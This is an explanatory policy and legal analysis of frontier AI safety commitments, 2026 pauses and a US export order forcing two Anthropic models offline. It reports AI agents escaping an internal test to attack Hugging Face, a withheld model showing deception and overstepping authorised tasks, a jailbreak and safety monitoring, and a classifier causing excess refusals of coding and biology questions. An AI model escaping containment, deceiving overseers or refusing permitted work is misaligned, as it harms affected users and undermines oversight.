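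The argument has some force against a pause by one company. It is a weaker reason for a Seoul signatory to drop its promise, because the commitments were meant to get competitors to make the same promise together. If every signatory copied Anthropic's conditions, one careless company could release all the others from their promises to delay. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the unconditional promise before anyone had tested it.

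GovAI researchers wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction was "rather negative", though they stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. People disagree about how firm those commitments had been. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the old policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses facing the Sirens.

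Anthropic may also have departed from the Seoul commitments, depending on how one reads them. The fourth paragraph seems to require an unconditional promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate, which Anthropic no longer makes. But the commitments allow a company's approach to evolve, and Anthropic published its reasons. It could also argue that a threshold may take account of the risk from other companies' models. The text is loose enough to permit that reading, although a threshold that moves whenever a competitor behaves badly offers little protection.

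In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to stop development whenever it considers that appropriate. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect training and release. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

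### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy models that reach the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are necessary, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

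The same revision weakened OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI made its promise partly conditional on rivals ten months before Anthropic did.

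The Critical threshold had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

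This did not necessarily break the framework or the Seoul commitments, since both allow release with adequate safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and restricted the most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, itself decided whether these safeguards were adequate.

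By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds set in a document that mostly dated from 2023. It is reasonable to update safety rules after learning more about the danger, and the measures OpenAI announced at the time were stricter than before. But a company that can rewrite its limits just as its models reach them can also loosen them.

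Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose severe risks without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. This requirement applies to models not yet on general release, and it would not by itself prevent Google from using an unapproved model internally.

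Google has kept this condition, whereas Anthropic dropped its pause. But Google also points to its competitors, acknowledging that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, judges the revision an improvement overall but finds its new section on governance thin. It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability", a criticism that also applies to the other two companies.

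### Can the law hold a company to its promise?

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable, because it penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks. But each company chooses which promises to include in that framework. Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and states that it handles legal requirements "through separate documents". The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than as SB 53 defines it. A promise in the voluntary policy, including one to delay, may therefore have no legal force under the act unless Anthropic repeats it in its compliance framework.

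The other route is to treat a broken promise as a deceptive statement. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission has broader power over deceptive business practices. Either could apply if a company told the public that a model was below its threshold when the company's own tests showed otherwise.

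A change of policy is much harder to attack as deception. A promise about the future is not false merely because the company later abandons it. When Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it would not train models without adequate safeguards, it presumably meant what it said, and it openly announced the change in 2026. Careful wording reduces the legal risk further. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as "public goals" and "not hard commitments", so missing one would hardly show deception. Even if a case succeeded, the company might only have to pay a fine or correct its statement, and the model could keep running.

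Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to deciding whether to proceed after assessing the risk, and in their case the commitment is connected to a binding law.

### When companies have stopped by choice

OpenAI carried out the most extensive halts of 2026, after its agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload individually before letting it resume. This halted inference, which OpenAI's framework had not promised to do.

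OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company said it slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. A Seoul-type threshold therefore contributed to the pause, but it is impossible to tell whether it would have been enough without the attack.

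One lasting result was a rule about when to stop. OpenAI's monitoring system now alerts staff if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is more concrete than anything in the Seoul commitments because it sets a trigger and a deadline and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It is also an internal procedure, which OpenAI can change without anyone else's approval. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

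In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Jain's explanation concerned how the model behaved, whereas the High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, so the decision does not appear to have followed from a Seoul-type threshold. The company still withheld a model because its safeguards were not good enough, which is the effect the commitments were meant to produce.

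On the day of that report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter principle for training, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The paper called full safety cases an aspiration, and OpenAI was still writing the framework that would codify the practice.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic seems to have used the general freedom to pause that it wrote into its policy in April. The policy's two conditional promises, which apply only when Anthropic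 has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safety measures, do not seem to have required the delay.

Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. This is closer to the Seoul commitments because it ties deployment to a safeguard, but Anthropic chose the standard and can decide when it has met it. The training delay may have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Other companies keep working in the meantime, which is the problem Anthropic raised when it dropped its unconditional promise.

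### Voluntary arrangements with the US government

The US government has also relied on voluntary agreements, though it is more involved in them. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials test their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would check the models for national security risks, including cyberattacks.

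An executive order in June extended this approach. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic policy, describes a voluntary 30-day period in which developers would share their most advanced models with government agencies before public release. One advantage over the Seoul commitments is that someone outside the company examines the model. But a company that can decline the review can presumably also ignore its result, so the agencies would need some other legal power to stop a release.

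Rostoum reports that the American and British governments had both reviewed Anthropic's model Fable 5 before its release. The Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls that same month to force it offline. In Rostoum's view, this "turned voluntary review into required oversight". The episode also weakened companies' incentive to cooperate, since submitting a model for review did not assure them that they could keep selling it.

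In September the White House tried a broader agreement. On the 29th, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

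*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord puts more weight than the Seoul commitments on who checks a company's controls, and less on when the company should stop. An auditor could make a promise to stop more credible by confirming that the company had tested its model honestly and had a working way to shut it down. However, the auditor would have nothing to enforce if the company had set no threshold for stopping.

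In December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could include a tested shutdown procedure. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

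## What happened when the US government forced two models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers that night. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised to work more closely with officials. One customer sued but dropped the case once the models returned, so the court did not decide whether the order was lawful.

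### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had access to much the same abilities.

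Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's Mythos models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A separate dispute over military use of Anthropic's models had also damaged relations, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

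Even so, the government seems to have allowed the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld that officials had approved it after reviewing the model. Three days after the launch, officials wanted the model withdrawn.

In between, officials had learned of a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

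### The order of 12 June

Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials spent hours asking the company to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be largely true if the two sides spent hours on the phone that day but the government had given no earlier warning.

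The order itself is firmer evidence than these recollections. Lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis because the government had not released it, but Bloomberg published the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on 16 June. Anthropic had received it at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the main requirement, which was that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

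Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. The requirement would last until the department revised or cancelled it in another letter, and Anthropic could apply for licences through the department's usual online portal, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains.

In his letter, Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires, but he apparently gave no facts to show that it existed. Reporters who saw the letter described its reasons differently. Freifeld wrote that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy or obtain the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern.

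The letter allowed Anthropic to keep both models running for American citizens and permanent residents inside the United States, so it did not order a shutdown. If Marlow had received the same letter about Heron, it could no longer have served customers in Brazil or a Brazilian student in Boston. On a literal reading, it could not have served an American on holiday in Paris either, because the requirement covered every destination as well as every foreign person.

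Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because Anthropic could not tell which users inside the United States were foreign. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, and it took effect immediately, which left no time to build a nationality check. Applying for licences might have worked for a few dozen Glasswing partners, but hardly for a product that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

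### How quickly Anthropic complied

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5 by running a script that sent it a one-word greeting through Anthropic's API about once a minute. The model last answered at 9:57pm Eastern time. The next attempt, at 9:59pm, failed with an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable and a recommendation to use an older model. He therefore lost access about four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

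The wording of the error message makes a deliberate withdrawal much more likely than a fault, and the time fits Herrera and Nolan's report that both models were offline by 10pm. But the log covers only one account and one way of reaching one model. At 9:01pm Willison could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat and coding products, and he did not record when that access ended. His log also cannot show when Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, when Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped offering Fable 5 through their cloud services, or whether Anthropic cut off its foreign employees earlier.

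The deadline for complying with the order is disputed. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a customer's allegation in court that Anthropic had about 90 minutes, but HEAL Security's detailed summary of the letter mentions no deadline. If the 90 minutes began at 5:21pm, they ended at 6:51pm, three hours before Willison lost access, according to the log. The period may have started with an earlier telephone call, as Herrera and Nolan's account suggests, or Anthropic may have missed the deadline.

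### From partial access to full restoration

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, which many security specialists think no developer can currently provide. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

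Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

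So the department released the version with fewer safeguards first. That sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could vet a list of named organisations but not the general public. It also means they did not consider the model too dangerous to run.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the remaining restrictions ended on the evening of 30 June. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public post in which Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn". Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July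 and to the cloud companies' soon afterwards.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own post of 30 June lists four commitments in more detail, some of which continue earlier work:

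- Before broad release, it will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
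- It will work with officials and competitors towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic questions in biology.

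The government kept some influence after the order ended. On the day Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

### The legal basis, step by step

Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and knowledge to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The June order was lawful only if BIS had the authority to act by private letter, the risk met the legal test, the models counted as something BIS controls, and giving a customer access counted as an export.

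The least unusual part of the order was its form, an "is informed" letter. Such a letter notifies one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and it takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they typically name specific trading partners who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. The June letter instead covered every foreign national in the world.

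One of the two powers Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve a "military-intelligence end use", or reach a military-intelligence user, from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for such a risk in what the public already knew about the models' offensive abilities. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence worldwide for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

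Commerce could reply that a rule limited to the listed countries would miss the most dangerous users, because a Chinese intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name and Anthropic already barred users in China. But that reasoning would also justify a worldwide restriction on almost any useful online product, which would make the regulation's list of countries pointless.

The other power, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the procedure attached to it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, cites § 4817(b)(2)(B), which they read as requiring consultation among agencies and public notice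 before the department identifies a technology as emerging.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He explained that BIS does not necessarily put "is informed" letters through the process it uses for licences, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His explanation addresses the form of the order, but not why the Commerce Department could skip any procedure that Congress attached to the power over emerging technologies.

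BIS also had to treat the models as controlled items. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter did not identify that other item. The firm believes that BIS had never before controlled a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. The Biden administration issued a rule covering weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and referred to something else.

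### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An export control on weights would plainly apply if Marlow copied Heron's weights from Virginia to its servers in Ireland, because the file would leave the country. But a customer in Brazil who sends a question to the servers in Virginia receives only an answer, not the weights.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed export rule. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country legally counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule applies only if Anthropic "releases" Fable 5 to users by letting them send it prompts.

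Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology does not reveal it. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter, and software companies had relied on them for years.

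The part of the order that covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers had the best legal support, because someone who can open the weight files has access to the technology itself. It may also have been the least helpful part. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic could also have invoked the regulations' exemption for software that its maker has disseminated widely. The Harvard essay calls this defence plausible. It seems weaker for a hosted model than for a published one, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none could obtain a copy.

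Commerce's best argument is based on the model's outputs rather than its weights. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a user abroad, that code might be information necessary to develop or use a cyber tool that BIS already controls. The user would undoubtedly have received the code, so Commerce would have no difficulty showing that it was released. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such outputs.

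But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with cyberattacks, and an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access. Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic could not reliably block the dangerous answers. That argument would depend on the dispute over the jailbreak.

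Commerce could also cite distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving foreigners access to it may gradually give them the technology.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release. Commerce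 might respond that distillation is easier and more damaging, but that is a reason to change the rule.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. The bill is only moderate evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and it was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. But together with BIS's own earlier advice, it makes the department's reading hard to defend.

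Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was "at least" plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An order limited to access to weights or a defined class of outputs would have been easier to justify. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for models of concern under an existing temporary category of controlled items, so every developer would know which models BIS meant to restrict.

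### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because none had exceeded Mythos's capability. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

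Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. On 12 June it wrote that it had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but reported that every other model it tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

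Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison with other models, and the government offered little to rebut it. When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed Kessler in July, he answered that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, the department's own researchers thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick treated as inadequate in his order.

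Officials had a better argument than the one Sacks made. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, but a government may reasonably worry about the next one. Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But that risk already existed on 9 June, when the government had apparently approved the release, and it remained on 1 July because the new classifier dealt only with the particular technique that Anthropic considered minor.

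The speed of the fix also counts somewhat against Anthropic. The company had a working classifier in less than three weeks, so it might have avoided the order by promising one on 12 June. A Lawfare columnist advised companies to "just say yes" when officials ask them to reassess their guardrails. That would have been prudent, though it is unclear whether officials would have accepted a promise while Fable 5 stayed online.

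### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged it on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

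Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and planned to seek a preliminary injunction against its enforcement. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from some controls.

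Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The same thing could easily happen with another short order, because a customer needs time to prepare a case and the government can end the dispute by withdrawing the restriction before a judge rules.

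### What the government gained

The Commerce Department got two models withdrawn worldwide in under five hours, without going to court or using a law written for AI. This is much faster than the civil lawsuit that SB 1047 would have required. The order worked partly because Anthropic is an American company that controlled access to both models, and partly because it chose to obey even though it called the order a mistake. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered this.

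The department did this with a blunt order that cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models, and American customers whom the order did not cover. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. An order that Anthropic could have applied to a smaller group of users would have done less damage, but the department would have had to give the company time to build the necessary checks.

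Other developers took notice. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its next models to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies that do not follow the voluntary review process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat of another letter may therefore influence a company even if a court would eventually strike the letter down.

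That threat concerns supplying a model to other people. Lutnick did not order Anthropic to stop training, delete weights or halt a model on its own servers, and export law offers no obvious way to require those things of a company whose staff are all American. A similar order would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later. The government has also not used this power against a developer that refuses to comply. To punish one, it might have to persuade a judge that answering a prompt is an export, which it did not have to do in June.

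## Which other existing US powers could compel a halt?

An export-control letter can stop a company from supplying foreigners, but it works poorly against a danger that stays inside the United States. Suppose agents running on Heron escape from a test in Virginia and begin attacking water utilities in Ohio. Marlow, its staff and the victims are all American, and officials want Heron off by tomorrow. The soundest route is a court order, which requires someone with a legal claim against Marlow. The Defense Production Act might work faster, but no president has tried to use it to stop an AI model. Most other powers require a foreign threat or a war, or bind only the government.

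### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress has since widened the meaning of "national defense" several times. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of laws that might apply to AI, cites official guidance that the act's strongest powers extend to cyberattacks and catastrophic disasters. An attack on Ohio's water supply could therefore qualify without any foreign involvement.

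Much of the Defense Production Act gives the government no power to order a halt. Title III funds production. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration said it would use the act's funding to increase refining output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Title VII lets the government collect information, and President Biden used it in a since-rescinded executive order that required AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and weights. Title VII also protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the president. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to pause large training runs together. That would address Anthropic's complaint that a company pausing alone only falls behind, but any company could refuse to join.

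Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes a routine power from a drastic one. Agencies routinely require companies to fill government orders before anyone else's. The president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate to promote national defence. The statutory text does not mention stopping a product because it is dangerous.

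A priority order might stop Heron indirectly. LawAI reports a suggestion that the government could claim priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. An agency could order so much computing time on Heron's servers that Marlow had none left to run the model. The agency would need a real use for the servers and the money to pay for them, and a judge might recognize an order meant only to displace Heron as a pretext.

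Allocation is more direct, because the Commerce Department's regulations under the act provide for directives that require a company to stop producing an item or prohibit the use of particular services or facilities. The War Production Board set a wartime precedent in 1942, when it ordered most American gold mines to close under an earlier statute with similar wording on allocation. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners no compensation.

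However, the board closed the mines to free their workers and equipment for more useful mining, not because anyone thought gold was dangerous. To follow that example closely, the government would have to argue that it needed Marlow's chips for something else. The act also restricts the use of Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, unless the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Marlow would argue that this limit protects its service, and the government would struggle to show that a model it wants to switch off meets that test.

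Recent practice offers little support for using the allocation power to shut down a model. LawAI found that no administration had used the power since the Cold War, whereas Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic as a use. Even then, the government was directing goods to where it wanted them rather than ordering a halt. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim a vast power from vague wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently applied this principle, the major questions doctrine, when it struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

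The government has threatened to use the act against an AI developer, but to obtain a model rather than halt one. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that he would invoke it unless the company, which was refusing to allow its Claude models to be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, accepted the Pentagon's terms for using them. Rozenshtein thought the government had a respectable case for demanding the existing model without contractual limits. He thought it had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain the model, because the act does not clearly let officials demand a product that a company does not make. An order to stop would avoid that particular difficulty, since Marlow would not have to make anything.

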